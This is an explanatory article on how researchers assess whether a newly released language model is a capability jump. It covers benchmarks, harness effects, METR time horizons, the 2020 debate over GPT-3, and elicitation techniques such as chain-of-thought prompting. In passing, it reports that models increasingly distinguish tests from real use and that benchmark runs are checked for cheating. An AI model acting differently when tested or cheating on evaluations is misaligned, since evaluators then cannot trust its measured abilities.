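# How Researchers Recognise and Assess Capability Jumps in Large Language Models at Release

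## What a capability jump is and what can be known on release day

A capability jump is a gain in an artificial intelligence system's ability that is clearly larger than the earlier trend would have given by the same date. People mostly use the term when a company releases a new large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The leading companies release new models several times a year. Within days of each release, researchers, customers and officials want to know whether the model is a routine improvement or a jump, and they have to judge from little evidence, much of it from the company itself.

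### The basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. The model guesses the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. Training loss measures how wrong these guesses are on average, and it falls in a regular way as developers add computing power and data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites work that found a smooth relationship across six orders of magnitude. But nobody can tell from the loss whether a model can repair a program or draft a contract, and ability on a single narrow task sometimes rises much more abruptly than the loss falls.

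A prompt is the text a user gives the model. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes some worked examples, and the model continues the pattern without further training. For example, a user might give three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence for the model to translate. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the technique famous in 2020. Post-training is what the developer does to the model after its initial training on text, such as refining it for particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that improvements increasingly come from post-training techniques.

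A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and runs it through each task. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

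A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. Developers save many checkpoints, so an outside tester with early access may have a different one from the one customers later get. The system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of the model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners in April 2026, is more than 240 pages long.

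### Three claims that people mix up

Much launch-day discussion mixes three claims: that the model scores higher than the previous best model, that it scores higher than expected from the trend, and that it makes new uses practical. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company releases a large bookkeeping model every January and a small, cheap one every July. Both lines have gained ten points a year on a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks, and the latest scores are 70% for the large model and 50% for the small one. The company then releases three more models.

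| Release | Score | Best earlier score | Score the trend predicted | What accountants do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, January | 74% | 70% | 80% | Check every entry, as before |
| Small model, July | 68% | 74% | 60% | Check every entry, as before |
| Large model, the next January | 74% | 74% | Over 80% | Check only the entries that the model flags as doubtful |

The January model beats everything before it and still falls short of the trend. The small model is well ahead of the trend for small models, though the company already had a better one and no accountant works any differently. The last model gains nothing in score, yet it changes the job, because its flags are reliable. (Where the comparison is between successive top models on a rising trend, a score above the trend is also a score above the last model. It takes a second product line, as here, to pull those two claims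 fully apart.)

Only the small model is a capability jump, and a modest one. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from an AI Impacts project that searched the history of technology for sudden progress, measures a jump by converting the gain since the last data point into years of progress at the old rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed. The small model gained 18 points, or 1.8 years of progress, in one year, so it is 0.8 years ahead. AI Impacts only counted discontinuities of more than ten years, a threshold that seems far too high for a field where new models replace old ones within months.

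Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on whether the trend is measured against time or against inputs, meaning computing power, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues assume that general AI ability will not make large jumps relative to inputs, but they assume nothing about how fast it will improve over time. A developer that spends ten times as much on its next model could produce a jump relative to time but not to inputs. Outsiders seldom know on release day what the developer spent, so in practice they measure against time.

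Anthropic made versions of all three claims for Mythos Preview, each with less confidence than the last. It described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model. It put the new model above the earlier trend but warned that the error bars were quite large. On new uses, only one of 18 surveyed staff members thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

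### A jump need not be a surprise

A capability surprise is a result that informed people did not expect, judged by their earlier predictions, so it depends on the forecasters as much as on the model. AI Impacts found many developments that were ahead of the best-guess trend but should not have surprised anyone, because the earlier data were so sparse or noisy that the next point could have fallen almost anywhere. Conversely, a model that falls exactly on the trend will surprise anyone who expected the trend to stop.

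The same finding can also surprise one expert and not another. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's current rate of improvement on well-defined tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the result did not surprise him, but that he was surprised by how many people it did surprise, including METR's own team. Readers can check a claim like his only against a forecast recorded before the result.

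### The order in which evidence comes in

The developer's document comes first. The developer has a product to sell and chooses which scores to publish, but it also knows that outsiders will rerun many of the tests, and the published figures are mostly sound. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models with its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 hard science questions, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but by at most 2.8 points, which is within the noise for a test this small. In one exception, Anthropic claimed 65% on the same benchmark for its October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs and attributed the gap to test settings. These comparisons cover only published scores, so they don't help with the scores a developer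 leaves out.

Reports from early testers come next. Some testers work for the developer, and others are outsiders whom the developer picked. The outsiders have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, since they will want access next time. Testers' evidence can be quite specific. In one outside test, an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning project, where Anthropic's previous best model had found two. But first impressions tend to be too favourable. In the early weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

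Independent benchmark runs take longer. Organisations such as Epoch AI and METR depend on a reputation for accuracy, but they also want to publish while people are still interested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process: staff choose a harness using a small set of practice tasks, run the model six times on each task in the main set, for about a thousand runs, and then check suspicious runs by hand for cheating. This typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. Testing a model soon after release can also lower its score. Epoch AI found that the outside services through which testers reach open models handle the newest ones noticeably worse, with cut-off answers and failed requests. Even careful independent results may get little attention, since, as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out, they are not the ones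 people cite most.

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known single number about new models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is defined in the same way. Neither measures how long a model can work unattended. A model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

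The 50% and 80% horizons can differ widely. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The estimates are also rough, with a margin of error on the 50% figure that ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. One of the method's creators, writing for METR (2026), saw little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Published estimates can also change without any change to the model. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when it adopted a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026).

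Measurement uncertainty can make it hard to tell whether a release beat the trend. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice its estimate for the previous leader two months earlier, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that the model was better than its predecessors but that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

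In the weeks after the benchmark runs, people use the model for their own work. Most have no stake in how it is judged, but they have no control group, and those who are delighted or disappointed write about it more than the rest. There are many users, though, and Shah and colleagues expect that together they will probably find an ability that the developer missed.

Evidence of a model's effect on work arrives last and comes closest to settling whether the model has made new uses practical. Some of it comes from employers and academic economists, but a good deal comes from developers studying their own staff, and they have an interest in the result. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity by about four, yet the company estimated that its overall research progress sped up by less than a factor of two, partly because computing power limits how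 many ideas anyone can test. By October 2026, some of its employees were putting the gain from its latest model as high as twelve times in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam argues from usage data released by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark horizons suggest, and that the gap is growing. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same kind of detail.

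### Two ways to be wrong

Assessors can miss a jump, or they can announce one that did not happen.

A missed jump leaves people unprepared. Developers can build tests and safeguards in advance for abilities they expect. Shah and colleagues allow that a crash effort after the event may sometimes work, but they call it expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy. They accept surprises that are small, rare and confined to one narrow skill. They worry more about a model that goes from useless to reliable in a single step, or one that improves everywhere at once. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

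Wrongly declaring a jump wastes money and damages credibility, and it can lead a developer to withhold a useful model needlessly. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thought people were making this mistake when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. He objected that success half the time is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that the model sat close to the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The stakes are higher for governments, which face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

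A lower bar for declaring a jump means fewer misses and more false alarms. Anthropic handles this by using its trend measurement mainly to rule out the possibility that AI is speeding up its own development. If the trend in its models' abilities has not bent upwards, the company can be fairly sure this is not happening; if it has, staff look for the cause. This approach accepts some false alarms at the start and relies on the inquiry to identify them. For Mythos Preview the trend had bent upwards, and Anthropic concluded that human research was responsible. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who did the work, which it admitted was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

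## GPT-3 in 2020: the first verdicts and how they changed

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, and one of the first detailed reviews called it disappointing. By December the paper had won a Best Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its scores had not changed, but many more people had used the model. Critics and defenders both wrote down their reasons in the first weeks, so we can check which reasons were good.

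### The paper

In 2020 most language systems depended on fine-tuning, in which developers trained a general model on a large body of text and then trained it further on examples of one task. The results were good, but every new task needed its own examples, usually thousands and sometimes hundreds of thousands. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a large enough model could do without this step and work out the task from its prompt. OpenAI had tried the same thing in 2019 with GPT-2, which scored only 4% on one benchmark of factual questions.

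GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and the largest comparable model before GPT-3 had 17 billion. GPT-3 otherwise had nearly the same design as GPT-2 and learned in the same way. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see how each ability grew with size. In the tests, the model received an instruction with no examples, one example, or as many as fitted in the prompt, usually between 10 and 100.

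The results ranged from the best ever recorded to no better than chance. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Task | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
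| ARC (Challenge) | Answer school science questions | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| RACE-h | Read passages from high-school English exams | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, averaged | – | – | 71.8 | 89.0 |

GPT-3's clearest lead was on LAMBADA, where it beat the previous best by 18 points once it was given examples showing that the answer was always a single word. Other researchers had recently used this benchmark to argue that making models bigger was no longer worth it, because doubling the size had gained only 1.5 points. On TriviaQA, using only what it had learned in training, GPT-3 narrowly beat a fine-tuned system that could look up answers in 21 million documents.

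GPT-3 trailed the best fine-tuned model on SuperGLUE by 17 points. It barely beat BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model with a few hundred million parameters, which scored 69.0. On one of the eight tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, which is about chance.

Brown and colleagues also devised their own tests. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions, but only about one in ten five-digit additions. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got only half of the two-digit additions right. In another test, about 80 Americans tried to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from articles by people. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 86% when the articles came from a deliberately bad model.

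OpenAI did very little to promote the paper. Its web page, *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020), went up the same day and reproduced the abstract. Outsiders could not yet try the model, so for the first weeks nearly everyone had to judge it from the paper.

### The case against

Within days of the GPT-3 paper, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked in machine learning, published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He was not a sceptic of language models. He had used GPT-2 at all four sizes that OpenAI released, had fine-tuned it on at least 11 collections of text, and ran a Tumblr chatbot built on it.

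His first complaint was that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what very large models could do before people knew. In his view GPT-3 only repeated that point, since by 2020 several groups had built similar models larger than GPT-2, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and everyone knew that size helped.

He was also unimpressed by few-shot prompting. If the model really learned a task from the examples in its prompt, more examples should steadily improve its performance. But the paper's SuperGLUE graph showed a gain from the first example and little more from later ones. He later found a graph he had overlooked, for the task of removing stray symbols from words, in which larger models gained much more from extra examples. He called it more impressive but did not change his mind.

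The arithmetic test puzzled him for a related reason. Brown and colleagues gave the model 50 solved sums before each question, but anyone who can add does not need 50 examples to see that the task is addition. GPT-3 would hardly have needed them if it had learned arithmetic from its training text. If it was instead working out the rules from the examples, that would be an astonishing general ability, and Brown and colleagues did not claim that. He later suggested testing this by inventing a fake arithmetic and seeing whether GPT-3 learned it as well as the real kind.

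He then argued that the gains were too uneven to justify expecting much from even larger models. In the comments under his post, he went through the paper's graphs task by task. On about eleven tasks, he saw curves that had mostly flattened out by 175 billion parameters and seemed unlikely to reach the level of the fine-tuned models. Some other curves were too noisy to read. Curves for a third group of tasks, including translation and some common-sense questions, were still rising.

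His practical objection was that, in his experience, spending a few days preparing a dataset for the exact problem gave better results than anything he could do without one. Few-shot prompting replaced that preparation with a search for a good prompt, usually gave worse results, and needed a vastly larger model. He expected people who wanted a tool to always prefer fine-tuning.

One experiment did strike him as remarkable, and he could not understand why the paper gave it so little attention. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and asked it to use the word in a sentence. When the definition said that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, the model wrote about a girl doing "crazy farduddles" during a game of tag. Psychologists use similar tests with children, and earlier language models had struggled with them. Yet OpenAI showed only a handful of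 cases and did not measure a success rate.

### The replies

The post also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers interested in AI, where it drew more than 40 comments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, accepted that GPT-3 used the same method as GPT-2 but drew the opposite conclusion. The GPT-2 paper had predicted that the same design would become more capable and more general as it grew, and the prediction had now held at more than 100 times the size. Another commenter said the result had raised their confidence that language models could be scaled up successfully from about 60% to 90%.

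A commenter, dxu, asked nostalgebraist what he would have predicted about a 175-billion-parameter model before seeing the paper, and argued that without a clear prediction he could hardly call the results unsurprising. nostalgebraist answered that he would have expected larger models to score better and fine-tuned models to stay well ahead, and both had happened. dxu thought this too vague to count, since it amounted to saying that existing trends would continue to some unknown degree.

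dxu also read the graphs differently. He listed eight tests on which smaller models had made little or no progress and larger ones had then improved quickly, and he saw no reason to assume that the curves which still looked flat would stay flat. nostalgebraist went back to the graphs and decided that the supposed jumps were mostly noise.

Some replies went much further. One commenter called GPT-3 the first "proto-AGI" (an early form of artificial general intelligence) and thought that more parameters would inevitably lead to complex algebra. This claim was premature, because GPT-3 got nine out of ten five-digit sums wrong. Those results did not show that it had learned addition in general, let alone that algebra would follow.

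Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had experimented with GPT-2 at length, first left a short, rude comment comparing nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the stock figure of the unhelpful peer reviewer. He gave a proper answer in a long essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he argued that the standard benchmarks had largely missed what was new about GPT-3. No one would have expected the jokes it could write, or a mostly working JavaScript tutorial, from its LAMBADA score. He wanted researchers to find ways to measure this kind of flexibility. He admitted that he was surprised too, because the results of earlier large models had led him to suspect that the gains from size were already tailing off and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters.

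### Access, samples and the award

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting selected users try GPT-3 through an API, an interface for sending text to the model on OpenAI's computers and getting its reply. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had assumed few-shot prompting was a way to show off what the model knew, and that nobody would seriously offer it as a product.

Users soon started posting what GPT-3 had written for them. Gwern published a large collection of its poems, parodies and other creative writing, and he dates public interest in the model from this period rather than from the paper. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) inadvertently supports this dating by placing GPT-3's unveiling in July 2020, around the time the samples were spreading and more than a month after the paper came out.

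Shared samples are poor evidence of how often a model succeeds, but they are much more useful for showing that it can do something at all. A few passable parodies were enough to show a doubtful reader that GPT-3 could write them, and users with access could quickly try new requests themselves.

Four peer reviewers also assessed *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) for NeurIPS, which published their reviews on its page for the paper. The first called the work ground-breaking, described the model's ability to do tasks without fine-tuning as "in my opinion unforeseen", and recommended the paper for the best paper award. The second was impressed but pointed out that GPT-2 had already used the same method. The third thought that either these models could reason surprisingly well or the tests needed replacing. The fourth, much like nostalgebraist, found the improvements "not that surprising",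 since OpenAI had simply used more data, parameters and computing power. This reviewer saw little scientific insight in the paper but still thought it deserved to be accepted for the engineering and the range of experiments.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 sequel, Gwern describes how opinion of GPT-3 reversed. When the paper appeared, there was "much scoffing", and the view that it was disappointing "was the consensus". Half a year later, the samples had been impressing people for months, the paper had won its award, and researchers were claiming they had expected it.

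The other evidence fits this only in part. In a passage of his earlier essay that he seems to have written within weeks of the paper, Gwern describes remarkably little interest from researchers and a few dismissive remarks, but researchers who said nothing had not necessarily dismissed the paper. On LessWrong, the critic, nostalgebraist, was probably in the minority. dxu noted that Kokotajlo's reply had more votes than any other, another reader remarked on how many people had voted the post down, and nostalgebraist said he wrote it to head off the hype he expected. LessWrong was hardly typical of the research world, though. The NeurIPS reviewers were more typical, and they were favourable on the whole, but at least one of them wrote after the press had covered the paper, so their reviews can't show what researchers thought in the first week.

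Accounts from the following year mostly express surprise. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its training data. But some language researchers remained unenthusiastic. In an oral history of the field by Quanta Magazine (2025), Anna Rogers recalled giving up the idea of building another benchmark, because she would learn what GPT-3 could do without answering a research question. Her objection was about what counts as science, and someone could share it while fully accepting that the model was a great improvement. It seems quite likely that researchers were indifferent in the first weeks, but not that they agreed GPT-3 was a failure.

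### How the arguments held up

nostalgebraist was right that GPT-3 was GPT-2 made bigger, and nobody seriously disputed it. Later writers simply found the same fact exciting. For MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023), one of the most remarkable things about GPT-3 was that its gains came from "supersizing existing techniques". His mistake was to infer that because the method was familiar, the result was too. In May 2020 informed people disagreed about whether scaling would keep working. Gwern had half expected it to fail, and the researchers who studied LAMBADA had said in print that greater size was not the way forward. In a later review of his own post, nostalgebraist conceded that he had treated as settled a question that was still open.

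This suggests Kokotajlo had the stronger argument in that exchange, although the prediction he had in mind was a loose one. OpenAI's researchers had a precise forecast for training loss, and GPT-3 deviated from it only slightly over a further hundredfold increase in computing power. They also expected the model to be able to do more, but only in general terms. GPT-3 looks more like a jump when measured against time instead of computing power, because the largest comparable models went from 17 billion parameters to 175 billion within a few months.

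dxu's question was a fair one, but it counts against nearly everyone in the thread. Nobody there, dxu included, could point to a dated forecast of what a model of this size would do, and hindsight bias makes it easy to remember having expected whatever happened. nostalgebraist's forecasts about the future were more useful, because other people could check them.

One of these was that the flat curves would stay flat. He thought some gaps were unlikely to close, including the one on the word-meaning task, where GPT-3 had scored no better than chance. A commenter later reported that Matt Brockman had closed half of that gap by writing better prompts. nostalgebraist came to think that OpenAI had put almost no effort into its prompts. So at least some of his flat curves showed the limits of the prompts as well as of GPT-3.

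He was also too quick to attribute the sudden improvements to noise. Noise may explain some of them, but it can't explain the improvement in arithmetic. Each arithmetic test had 2,000 problems, so the random error on a score of 50% was only about one percentage point. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from about half to 100% between the two largest models. On the hardest part of ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller version scored close to chance, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best known result. Brown and colleagues put the random error on that test at 1.2 points.

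His reading of the SuperGLUE graph was more accurate. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large, so much of the benefit did come early. But this pattern did not hold for every task. The WebQuestions score nearly tripled between no examples and many, while on school science questions the examples made almost no difference. A flat curve is also not a problem for users, since someone who wants a paragraph translated is better off if one example is enough.

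The flat curve mattered more to whether GPT-3 was learning anything from its examples, and his doubts about that have held up well. Brown and colleagues admitted that they could not tell whether the model learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. Some later evidence points towards recognition. In a comment on nostalgebraist's follow-up essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), a user called janus described asking GPT-3 to sort lists of five numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain instruction, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt that looked like programming documentation. That last prompt contained no extra information about how to sort a list, so it seems to have triggered an ability the model already had.

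The argument about fine-tuning has the most mixed record. nostalgebraist's claim held up for fixed tasks with good datasets. One commenter misread a graph and credited GPT-3 with reaching nearly the best SuperGLUE score through clever prompting, when the result belonged to a much smaller fine-tuned model. nostalgebraist's rule of thumb was that a model of GPT-3's type had to be about 100 times larger to match the types people usually fine-tuned.

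But most of what people wanted from GPT-3 was one-off work with no dataset, such as a limerick or an awkward email. Nobody was going to collect thousands of examples for that, and with prompting they didn't have to. He had briefly considered this, writing that the value of few-shot prompting might lie in its flexibility, but set it aside because it did not match his experience of practical work. That experience came from a time when a task had to be worth several days' preparation before anyone would give it to a model, so he could learn little from it about which tasks would become worthwhile once the preparation took a minute.

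Working habits still took a while to change. In Quanta Magazine's oral history, the researcher Iz Beltagy says that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared "in a day", referring to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper. The models that won people over also differed somewhat from what either side had pictured. OpenAI had trained them further to follow instructions, so fine-tuning did turn out to be important, but the developer did this general training once, and users could then ask for whatever they liked in plain words. Prompting is now a standard technique, and later revisions of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) cover it as an ordinary way to use a language model.

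Gwern's point about benchmarks is the hardest to test, because he had no measure of the qualitative change he said they missed. The popularity of the samples suggests the change was real. The paper also reported some evidence of it, since readers' inability to spot GPT-3's news articles strongly hinted at the quality of its writing. Nostalgebraist already accepted half of Gwern's argument. He had written that GPT-2 was exciting because it was good at so many things that its score on any one benchmark hardly mattered, yet he cited GPT-3's middling SuperGLUE score as a sign of how small an advance it was.

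His remark about the invented words was more accurate than his verdict. GPT-3 wrote five sentences for that test, and all five were at least plausible. OpenAI did not repeat the test with a larger set of words or give it to the seven smaller versions, so readers could not tell from the paper whether the ability was new or GPT-2 already had it.

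## Finding out what the model can do: prompts, tools and test budgets

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers choose the prompt and the tools, decide how long the model may work and how many tries it gets, and sometimes train it further. If they do this badly, they can mistake a poor set-up for a weak model, as nostalgebraist partly did with GPT-3.

### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

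Solving a problem shows that a model can solve it, but failing means either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester tested it badly. The score alone doesn't show which.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried their best to write a prompt that worked and failed, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. Anyone who had stopped after the first two co-authors' attempts would have concluded that the model couldn't reverse a list.

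Success is also limited evidence. The model may have guessed, cheated or seen the answer in training, and we can't judge from one success how often it would succeed again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models.

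When a new model appears, poor elicitation can bias its comparison with the old model in either direction. Independent testers have had months to learn what suits the old model and only days with the new one, so they may underestimate a jump. Developers have often tuned their prompts and harness to the new model, so their own comparisons may exaggerate the jump.

### Wording, examples and written-out reasoning

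Even the phrase that asks for the final answer can change a model's score substantially. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions. The model scored 12.7% on a set of yes-or-no questions with one such phrase and 54.3% with another. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the lower score almost certainly came from answers that the marking program couldn't parse.

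Scores are also sensitive to the examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on labelling sentences as positive or negative, in which changing only the order of the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Adding more examples doesn't always help. On MultiArith, a benchmark of arithmetic problems that need several steps, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% with no examples and 33.7% with two, but only 33.8% with eight.

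Models improved much more when they wrote out their reasoning. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues, at Google, described chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example in the prompt includes its working. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

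In May, Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were unnecessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step", let the model write its reasoning, then gave that reasoning back to it and asked for the final answer. The table shows scores in per cent. GSM8K is a benchmark of school maths word problems, and PaLM 540B was Google's largest model at the time.

| Model | Benchmark | Technique | Without | With |
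|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | Worked examples (Wei and colleagues) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | Worked examples (Wei and colleagues) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | One added sentence (Kojima and colleagues) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | One added sentence (Kojima and colleagues) | 17.7 | 78.7 |

The exact wording of the added sentence made a large difference. On MultiArith, "Let's think" on its own gave 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. The reasoning also had to come before the answer. When Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA, another Google model, on GSM8K, it scored 14.3% with the reasoning first and 6.1% with the reasoning after the answer, about the same as with no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots didn't raise the score either, so the model needed the steps themselves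 and not just more room before answering.

Step-by-step examples made small models worse. A GPT-3 version with about 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, so a tester who tried the idea on a small model first would have had good reason to drop it. Kojima and colleagues also found that scores barely rose with model size under ordinary prompts but climbed steeply when the models reasoned in writing. They saw this in the original GPT-3 as well, so some of its arithmetic ability had probably gone unnoticed since 2020.

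Developers now train their models to reason before they answer. Testers use an effort setting to choose how much reasoning to allow, and this choice can also change the result.

### Measuring a technique in training compute

Seven points on one benchmark may be a much bigger gain than seven on another, which makes techniques hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used for training to get the same improvement without the technique.

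Researchers calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain by measuring a model's score with the technique, then estimating how much training compute a model without it would need to reach the same score. If the first model was trained with compute C and the second would need C′, the gain is C′/C.

Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score, and a technique adds 7. The technique then raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. A tester who leaves it out gets the score that a model trained with a fifth of the compute would get with it. If tenfold compute added 20 points on another benchmark, the same 7 points would match an increase of only 10^0.35, or about 2.2 times.

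Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a model with a technique beat a larger model without it. They expressed the gain from the technique as the increase in training compute that would improve performance equally, and such cases usually give a minimum for it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts and maths. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from using tools was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute.

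By the same method, few-shot prompting improved results on SuperGLUE as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would, though it helped less on other benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning was equivalent to more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks, and most of the techniques were equivalent to more than 5 times. Any extra training they needed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, but with some techniques the model took a hundred or more times as much compute to run.

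These figures are rough, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one. A technique with a gain of 20 also doesn't make a model as good all round as one trained with 20 times the compute. A calculator, for example, only helps with sums, while more training tends to help with almost everything. We also don't know how far the gains add up when testers combine techniques. But even rough figures show that missing a technique can be as serious an error as testing a much smaller model.

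### Tools and the harness

The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, the non-profit ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the test harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

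OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history where the benchmark's harness would have deleted it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize soon found a similar effect itself.

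ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next flagship model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, so its scores compare models under identical, minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. Its score shows what the model can do with the memory its developer built for it.

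The adapter affected the score far more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

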